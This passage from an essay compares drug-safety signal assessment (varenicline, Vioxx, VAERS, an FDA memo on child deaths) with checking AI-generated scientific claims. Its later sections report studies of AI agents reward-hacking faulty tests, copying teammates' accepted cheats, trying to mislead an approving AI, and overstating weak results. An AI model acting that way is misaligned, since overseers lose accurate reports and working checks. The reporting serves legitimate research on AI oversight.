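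Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues published that trial, EAGLES, in *The Lancet* in 2016. They randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a current or past psychiatric disorder, to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, followed by 12 weeks of follow-up. Participants also received dummy versions of the treatments they were not assigned, so neither they nor their doctors knew which one was real. The main outcome was a combined count of moderate and severe psychiatric events, from agitation to suicidal behaviour.

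| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric events, no psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric events, psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Not smoking from week 9 to week 24 (all participants) | 21.8% | 16.2% | 15.7% | 9.4% |

For smokers without a psychiatric disorder, this is strong evidence against the kind of risk the warning implied. The result is less clear for smokers with one. Their rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline than on placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher, so a moderate increase remained possible in the group doctors worried about most. The trial also left out people whose psychiatric condition was unstable. Ten of FDA's 19 outside advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to reword it and five to keep it. FDA removed it in December 2016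 and left milder text on the label.

The last row of the table gives some idea of the harm the warning did. For every 1,000 smokers it put off varenicline, about 61 fewer would be abstinent at six months if they used a patch instead, and about 124 fewer if they tried to quit without any drug. Some of those people would have relapsed later and others would have quit on another attempt, so the number of lives lost is smaller than the number of quitters lost. The number of smokers the boxed warning deterred is much less certain, because FDA had already issued public cautions about varenicline in 2007 and 2008, and the press had covered them widely.

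The 2009 decision was defensible, since suicide is irreversible and there was no good trial to rely on. The long wait that followed is harder to defend, because FDA asked for the right test when it required the warning, yet doctors couldn't read the results until nearly seven years later.

### Rofecoxib and a harm that looked ordinary

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, but it caused heart attacks. Spontaneous reports are bad at revealing that kind of harm. Reading the individual reports does not help, as an earlier example showed, and counting them can also fail.

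Suppose 100,000 people take a painkiller for a year. The drug doubles their heart attacks from 1,000 to 2,000 and causes 100 cases of a severe skin reaction that is otherwise very rare. Doctors attribute most of the heart attacks to age and report 1% of them, but they report 10% of the skin reactions. The drug has 5,000 reports in total. Heart attacks make up 0.5% of reports for other drugs, many of which treat heart disease, and the skin reaction makes up 0.05%.

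| | Heart attacks | Skin reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the drug caused | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reports received | 20 | 10 |
| Reports expected | 25 | 2.5 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The skin reaction raises an alert. The heart attacks, with ten times as many victims, look slightly rarer than expected.

The evidence on rofecoxib came from trials instead. FDA approved the drug in May 1999. In November 2000 Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published VIGOR, which compared it with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but there were 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group. (The published paper counted only 17 of the 20, an omission that the journal criticised in 2005.)

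VIGOR had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. To explain the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But the trial recorded only 24 heart attacks, so the true ratio between the groups' heart attack rates could have been as low as about 1.7, which a 40% protective effect would explain. Merck's explanation was unlikely, but the trial alone could not rule it out.

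FDA added the heart findings to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, without a boxed warning. APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, ended the argument. Of its roughly 1,300 rofecoxib patients, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues later pooled the earlier trials and calculated that, by the end of 2000, the data already showed about 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack with the drug (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. Their estimate is rough because it applies trial results to everyone who took the drug, but even a tenth of the lower figure, 8,800 cases, would be a disaster.

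By the rule above, the case for acting in 2000 was strong even if it was plausible that naproxen protected against heart attacks. L was large because heart attacks are common and irreversible. C was small because most patients could have taken another painkiller, with a drug to protect the stomach if necessary. Waiting for certainty was much harder to justify for rofecoxib than it would have been for a drug with no substitute.

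### A warning inherited from older drugs

A warning can also reach a label without any evidence about the drug itself. The suicide warning on GLP-1 drugs for obesity, which FDA asked to have removed after the trials and insurance records described earlier, was older than the alarm that began in Iceland in 2023. FDA explained that the warning had been on the labels of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound since their approval, which for Saxenda was in 2014. It came from reports about various older medicines used or studied for weight loss.

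The caution was reasonable at first, because European regulators had suspended rimonabant, an earlier obesity drug, in 2008 over its psychiatric side effects. But rimonabant works differently from GLP-1 drugs, and the same GLP-1 drugs never carried the warning when sold for diabetes. Wegovy's label therefore warned about suicidal thoughts while Ozempic's did not, although both drugs are semaglutide.

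Adding the paragraph to the label required no data on these drugs, but FDA needed all that evidence to remove it. Requiring strong evidence for removal makes some sense when the feared harm is suicide. But readers can't tell an inherited precaution from a finding, because both appear in the same section of the label. Someone building a reference set from Wegovy's label could have counted suicidal thoughts as a known harm and given an algorithm credit for flagging them.

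### An AI tool for proposing vaccine harms

The US government runs a separate reporting system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and anyone can submit a report. VAERS has the same gaps as the drug databases, and its public data also lack the normal rate of each illness, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* (2025) points out.

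In early 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes FDA, published a list of its AI projects. One was a generative AI tool to find patterns in VAERS and propose hypotheses about the harms of vaccines. *Wired* reported on the tool in February, and Mother Jones reprinted the story as *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*. HHS had not yet started using the tool.

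Experts told *Wired* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, could use the tool's output to support his agenda. The project dates from late 2023, before he took office, and the idea behind it is sound. VAERS has helped reveal real harms, including a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, said language models might find more, but expected "a lot of false alerts" that skilled people would have to follow up. He also pointed to staff cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs VAERS with FDA.

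A reporting ratio of 4 obviously needs explaining, but a language model can give a plausible mechanism and a few vivid cases along with its hypothesis, so the hypothesis may look as if someone has already investigated it.

### The FDA memo on ten child deaths

The best-known recent claim from VAERS shows what can happen when an official announces an unsettled hypothesis as a finding, although no algorithm was involved. Prasad (2025) was director of FDA's vaccine centre when he sent its staff *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* on 28 November 2025. He told them that career staff had examined 96 reported deaths and found at least ten children who died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He wrote that the staff's coding was conservative and that the real number was higher.

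The memo, which news organisations obtained the same day, gave no details of the ten cases. According to *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo*, an article from FactCheck.org, Prasad used the deaths to justify broad policy changes. For example, FDA would stop accepting antibody levels as evidence that a new vaccine works. Twelve former FDA commissioners replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this would slow vaccine updates, and that FDA staff had already reviewed the reported deaths and reached different conclusions.

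FDA said in early December that it intended to publish a report by the end of the month. The staff review instead became public in May 2026, when Ron Johnson (2026), a Republican senator who accuses the government of hiding vaccine injuries, attached it to a letter. It is dated 5 December 2025, a week after the memo. The reviewers had used the WHO-UMC categories for judging single cases:

| Was the vaccine the cause? | Deaths |
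|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Not assessable | 27 |

The seven children in the "probable" and "possible" rows were aged 7 to 16. All had received the Pfizer vaccine and developed symptoms within 15 days, and all seven deaths involved the heart. Five of the children had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which the label already listed as a side effect. The label did not mention deaths from myocarditis, and the reviewers recommended adding them to the labels of all mRNA COVID-19 vaccines.

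CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece, describes some of the cases. In one "probable" case, a healthy 7-year-old boy fell ill 12 days after his first dose and died two days later. The autopsy found myocarditis, and CDC's tests found none of the viruses that commonly cause it. In one "possible" case, a 13-year-old girl also died with an inflamed heart, but CDC found parvovirus B19, which can cause fatal myocarditis without any vaccine.

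### Objections and replies

The main objection is that Prasad described deaths rated only as "possible" as deaths "because of" a vaccine. His memo did say, in brackets, that staff had rated the deaths as likely, probable or possible, and he argued that these categories broadly count as related to the product. That convention is fair for choosing cases to investigate, but it does not establish that a vaccine killed a particular child, because the reviewers' definition of "possible" allows for an equally likely alternative explanation.

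*FDA vaccine chief's memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths*, the Inside Medicine article that first reported the staff's lower figures, called Prasad's statement false. Later documents partly support him. In *New Information Disclosed*, Tracy Beth Hoeg (2026), a former senior FDA official who had started the inquiry into these deaths, points to an email of 22 November in which career staff listed ten deaths as probably or possibly related. Prasad's figure therefore had a basis in the staff's list, but he left out most of the doubt attached to it.

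Between that email and 5 December, the staff moved three of the ten deaths to "unlikely" or "not assessable". Hoeg asks whether someone pressured the staff. Johnson (2026) writes in a second letter that the reason is still unknown. The change could reflect pressure or the kind of ordinary disagreement that FDA found when three experts assessed the same reports.

Hoeg also disputes how the reviewers treated parvovirus. She cites the pathologist James Gill, who says that about half the population carries traces of the virus and that its damage looks different under the microscope. If he is right about how common it is in children's hearts, finding it there does little to explain why a child died. Pathologists could check this by testing for the virus in children who died in accidents, as a kind of negative control.

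Both sides of the dispute over the size of the risk make weak arguments. Prasad reasons that underreporting makes ten an underestimate. Some deaths may well have gone unreported, but that does not show that the vaccine caused the reported ones. Inside Medicine divides the seven deaths by 138 million doses and gets at most one death per 19.7 million doses. But those doses were for children under 12, while some of the seven were teenagers, and the figure counts doses distributed rather than doses given. The reviewers said that nobody could calculate a rate from these data.

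Two other studies provide better evidence. A Korean study that FactCheck.org cites attributed 21 deaths to myocarditis from the vaccine among 44 million vaccinated people, most of them adults. An American study that CIDRAP cites recorded no cardiac deaths among 333 young patients with the condition. By the rule of three, the death rate among such patients could still be nearly 1%, and a hospital study would have missed a child who died suddenly at home. Fatal cases therefore seem to be real but very rare.

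Prasad went further and suggested that vaccination may have killed more healthy children than it saved. He correctly says that these deaths should be compared with the number of deaths vaccination prevented, not with the number of children who died of COVID-19. His suggestion depends on that comparison, but he admits that he doesn't know how many deaths vaccination prevented. The staff review expressly did not weigh benefits against risks.

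New label text about a known side effect has few downsides, so two probable cases with autopsies are enough to justify it. According to CIDRAP, the reviewers also wanted a boxed warning, which is more debatable given what happened with varenicline. A general change in how FDA approves vaccines has far greater downsides and is hard to reverse, so it needs stronger evidence than these deaths provide. The deaths also have no bearing on whether antibody levels predict protection.

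The proposed warning was the easier measure to take, but it stalled. In October 2026, The Highland County Press' *COVID Coverup*, an opinion piece that accuses FDA of suppressing evidence, reported that the agency had still not acted on it. In November, Johnson released another internal FDA review, covering 88 reported deaths in young adults. According to KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026), the review rated three of the deaths as possibly related to the vaccine, all in women aged 19 to 21 with myocarditis. FDA officials had discussed writing six such documents, and the status of many is unclear. HHS had told Inside Medicine in December 2025 that there was no final count of deaths.

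### Who may publish a machine-found hypothesis

Prasad's memo itself asked staff to keep debates inside FDA until they were ready for the public, but an episode from 2021 shows the risk of publishing nothing until experts have finished checking. By Johnson's account, FDA data-mining expert Ana Szarfman warned senior officials that masking was hiding alerts for COVID-19 vaccines. She ran a newer algorithm on VAERS and found about 25 statistically significant alerts that the old one had missed, including for sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy, a weakness of the face. Johnson writes that officials told her to stop, partly out of concern about anti-vaccine rhetoric.

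This is one side's account, and the roughly 25 alerts don't establish that any harm occurred. But masking is a real problem. FDA could have published the list in 2021 with its plan for checking each item. Instead, the public learned of the list five years later from a senator who presented it as proof of a cover-up. FDA's quarterly lists of potential drug signals are a precedent for publishing early.

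Limiting publication to regulators would not work, because the VAERS data are public and anyone can run a language model on them. Outsiders do have worse data, though, because the public files contain only the initial reports, without the corrections and medical records that arrive later (CDC, *About VAERS and the Collected Data*). An outside AI system would not have had the autopsy findings that the seven cases depended on.

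It is sensible to let anyone publish a machine-found hypothesis, provided they also publish the search behind it, but to expect more from people with authority. When a regulator says that a product killed someone, parents and doctors will reasonably assume that the agency has checked the evidence. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) warned that the memo's unverified claims could add to confusion among parents. An official who bases policy on a hypothesis should release the evidence for it on the same day.

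A disclaimer works poorly as a label when it is separate from the data. CDC makes users click "I Agree" on a page explaining that the number of reports alone is not evidence of cause. In the May letter, Johnson nevertheless treats the raw count of 39,077 deaths reported worldwide as enough reason for alarm, and stresses that 24% of them came within two days of vaccination. If 100 million people with a 1% yearly death rate were injected with salt water, about 5,500 would die within two days by coincidence. The real number would be lower, since people rarely get vaccinated when they are dying, but relatives and doctors are also most likely to report deaths that come soon after vaccination.

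The uncertainty has to be part of the claim, so that people can't easily quote one without the other. For the child deaths, the label could have read: "FDA staff judged that the vaccine probably caused two of 96 reported deaths and possibly caused five. They had no comparison group." The label should also include the next test and a date for reviewing the claim. Without a review date, a precaution can stay in place for more than a decade, as one did on Saxenda's label.

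## Where the comparison with drug safety fails

Drug regulators deal with claims that nobody can settle quickly. They would rather investigate a harmless drug than miss a dangerous one, and they can order a company to run a study. Many scientific claims from AI differ on at least one of these points, so a reviewer who followed the drug-safety procedure unchanged would waste effort on some and trust others too easily.

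### A proof that a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these are easy to find, and the hypothesis is that all the rest lie on a single line. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every year people claim to have proved it, and that they are almost always wrong.

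On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to read it.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this by testing whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how many failed attempts came before it, or whether anyone understands it.

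Recalculating a reporting ratio only reproduces the same excess, whereas rerunning a proof check shows whether the theorem is true.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the proof's code by the next day, and that several checking programs had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a Lean author can assume a statement without proving it, and a false assumption can be used to prove anything.

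### What people still had to check

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that lets a, b and c be any "natural number" looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

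That mistake makes the statement false, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version applied only to numbers that were both odd and even, it would be true because no such numbers exist. Every checker would accept the proof even though it would be worthless.

People had dealt with this problem for the Riemann hypothesis before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the statement easier to prove.

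Other AI proofs are less secure. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, yet a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

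Sometimes the statement alone is too long to check casually. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

For a formal proof, reviewers can ignore base rates, the size of the search and most of the other worries about an alert. They should spend their time on the statement being proved and run several separately written checkers. They don't have to understand the proof first. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why, and two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

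This certainty covers only the mathematics. If an AI system proved that a dose was safe in a mathematical model of the liver, someone would still have to find out whether real livers behave like the model.

### When a false alarm costs more than a miss

Drug-safety analysts accept many false alerts because a missed harm can injure people for years. Claims of benefit should meet a stricter standard, because acting on a false claim exposes people to a treatment that doesn't help them.

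Suppose an AI system reports that an existing drug prevents a fatal complication of some disease, and a trial to test this would take two years. If the claim is right, giving the drug to all 100,000 patients in the meantime would prevent 200 deaths from the complication. The drug's side effects would kill 40 patients whether or not the claim is right. Treating everyone before the trial ends is worthwhile only if the claim has more than a 20% chance of being true.

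The findings of the hospital group's AI system had a 9% chance of being real, which is too low to justify treatment here. But 9% would have been enough for a warning in the earlier example of a drug that might cause liver failure, where label text advising blood tests was the best choice at any probability from 5% to 40%.

The difference depends on the numbers, so it doesn't apply to every claimed benefit. If the complication killed far more people and the drug could save 2,000 of them, the threshold would fall to 2%, and missing the benefit could lead to as many deaths as missing a harm.

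Claims of safety need the most caution, because a false one has the same effect as a missed alert. If an AI system wrongly reports that a drug does not damage the liver, people may stop looking for the damage. Likewise, if it wrongly reports that a training method has made another AI system honest, people may stop checking that system for dishonesty.

When nobody acts on a theory, a mistake in it mainly wastes researchers' time. If 9% of claims are real, a laboratory would have to test about 11 to find a real one, which is practical if each test takes a week but not if each takes five years. For most AI claims, a reviewer therefore needs a low threshold for running a quick test and a much higher one for relying on the result.

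### When one system finds the claim and argues for it

In drug safety, different people usually do different parts of the work. A patient or doctor reports an event, a program counts the reports, and a specialist assesses them. Some reporters, such as a company that wants to protect its product, have their own motives, but no reporter chooses the program's formula or writes the assessment.

A single AI system may choose the hypothesis, analyse the data and explain why the answer makes sense. Its developers may also have trained it to produce answers that people like. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that this makes false claims more convincing. Language models learn to produce text that people find plausible, and training on human ratings pushes them further towards what raters prefer. The training doesn't directly reward the model for being right unless the developers also build in verification.

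In an experiment cited as evidence that people are easy to convince, reviewers mistook 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for real ones. The experiment tested whether abstracts looked genuine, which is only loosely related to whether a scientific claim looks true.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue more generally from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory. They describe a chain from the truth to the data, then to the AI's report, and then to the reader's judgment. If the report depends only on the data, and the judgment only on the report, each step can lose information about the truth but can't add any. So neither better writing nor a good grade from the same system adds evidence.

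The inequality is correct, but it sets a limit for an ideal reader who could extract everything from the raw data. No person can do that with 44 million side-effect reports, so an honest analysis gives people evidence they could not have obtained by reading the reports themselves. The limit also doesn't apply to a judge with outside information, such as the results of another experiment. The argument does rule out counting an explanation as extra support when the system derived it from the same data as the claim.

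The remedy is to restore the division of labour. People can decide which outcome to measure and which test to use before the system gets the data, and a separate team can redo the analysis. Reviewers can also look at the result and write down their doubts before they read the explanation, because it is much harder to think of alternatives after reading a fluent account of why the answer had to be true.

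### When the checkers are AI too

There are too few experts to redo every analysis, so AI systems will do much of the checking. If these systems make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence, like the agreement between the two hospital datasets that shared a bias. The systems can also influence one another.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that honest work could not pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the record had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

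Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a warning cut the number of cheats from 54 out of 84 to 18. But most agents ignored the warning when the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

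These experiments are good evidence that AI agents copy one another's misconduct. The AI reviewer caught nearly everything, so the experiments are not evidence that AI reviewers share the errors of the systems they review. However, a forbidden trick in a short program is probably much easier to spot than a hidden confounder in a medical study.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a competing OpenAI model, so a model that resists copying cheats in one setting may not resist in another.

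If ten agents approve a claim after each has seen the previous approvals, their agreement may be little better as evidence than the first agent's opinion. Each agent should therefore check the claim without seeing the others' verdicts. In Vaid's results, agents copied work even when it was labelled "rejected", which is also a reason to remove rejected work from their shared record. People can keep it in a separate archive.

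The Riemann proof is a useful case because Claude helped to find it and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision after AI agents had turned out to be very good at finding flaws in Lean's own kernel. Con-leche's approval alone would be questionable evidence, but the program comes with a proof that its method cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof.

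Mathematicians also ran the Riemann proof through checkers written by other programmers, because a bug in one checker would hopefully be absent from the others (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. The precaution is still sensible because it takes only computer time.

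### Claims that nobody has to follow up

Evidence about a drug keeps accumulating as long as patients take it. The FDA could study self-harm among people on GLP-1 drugs because insurers were already recording their care, and it could require the makers of varenicline to run a trial. But a claim that some gene predicts how cancer cells react to radiation gets no new evidence until somebody runs an experiment, and usually nobody is required to run one.

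The FDA resolved most of the potential drug safety signals it made public. Loke and colleagues followed signals from academic papers, which had no regulator to follow them up, and found no later study that confirmed any of them. Many AI claims also have no regulator to follow them up, so they will probably go untested too, even if other papers cite them.

More authority wouldn't remove the delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that clinical trials take years and could hold back drugs that AI discovers. They argue that many people end the discussion there, when they should go on to discuss how to test drugs faster.

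Nobody can compel most of these tests, so people need another incentive to run them. A journal could require anyone submitting a machine-found claim to name the experiment that would refute it. A company that wants scientists to rely on its system could pay outside laboratories to test a random sample of the system's claims. Until someone runs such a test, a claim should keep the label "untested", however old or widely cited it is.

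### What AI allows that patients' reports do not

In other ways, AI systems are easier to check than side-effect reports. Developers can run an AI system a thousand times on the same data and see how often it reaches the same conclusion, but a regulator can't repeat a week of medical practice to see whether doctors would report the same events. Developers can also save every query, failed analysis and discarded hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat could audit Kosmos partly because its data were public, and they published the prompts and Kosmos's reports so that others could check the audit.

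Developers can also test reviewers by planting false claims. They could remove a real effect from a dataset, have the system analyse the altered data and write its report, and then mix that report with genuine ones. If expert reviewers accept 30% of the reports about effects that aren't there, a convincing report is weak evidence that an effect exists. Drug-safety researchers can add artificial cases to a database, but they can't test the judgment of the patients and doctors who decided what to report.

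These methods have limits, since a system with a systematic error will repeat it on every run, and a planted claim may be easier to detect than a natural mistake. But they require few resources, and overseers can use them to answer questions that drug regulators can only guess at.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program.

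The researchers built in many of the safeguards that drug-safety papers often lack:

- Each agent described its method in writing before it saw any results, and could not change the description afterwards.
- The agents never saw the test questions. For each behaviour there was also a second test that they did not know existed.
- The researchers kept a record of all 1,601 methods that the agents tried.

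For all ten behaviours, the method with the best score also improved the model's result on the hidden test. If the methods had no effect, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The improvements also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours the humans worked on. That comparison was less fair, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, but the $4 doesn't include the computers that trained the models.

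They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which is a small version of searching until something looks significant. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the AI that approved its plans. None of the cheats became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 was used both to power the agents and to confirm the cheating, so the count could leave out tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

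A good score may also fail to capture what people care about. A model can do better on a deception test and still deceive people in situations that the test doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues found that methods did not generalise when the agents worked towards only one test, so they used three to five tests for each behaviour. They caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to score.

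### Research without a score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think AI falls short in such research. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a verifiable answer and how well it does on open-ended ones. On this view, Chen and colleagues showed what agents can do after people have done what may be the harder parts of research, choosing the problem and building the tests.

Their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents could not look up the papers' answers because they were not yet public. The papers' human authors then graded what the agents wrote.

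The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents handled all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the resulting failures as substantive findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments, and across dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the same weak results. The reviewers avoided at least some of the agents' errors, and the problem was that their criticism did not lead to better experiments.

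The agents in this experiment and the ones that beat the human researchers both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model can't explain the contrast, although the two teams gave their agents different tools and instructions. This supports the argument that having a score makes a large difference, as does the poor performance of models in "TASTE", where they had to judge research proposals.

Two papers are a very small sample, however. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models have since replaced both models tested. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more tests.

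The difficulty of a problem also doesn't determine how quickly its answer can be checked. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but a computer could check a proof in hours or days. A claim that one training method makes a model more honest may take years to settle, even if it took only an afternoon to produce. For claims of that kind, the design that Kirgis and colleagues used is worth copying. The system gets a question that experts have already answered but not published, and those experts compare the answers in detail.
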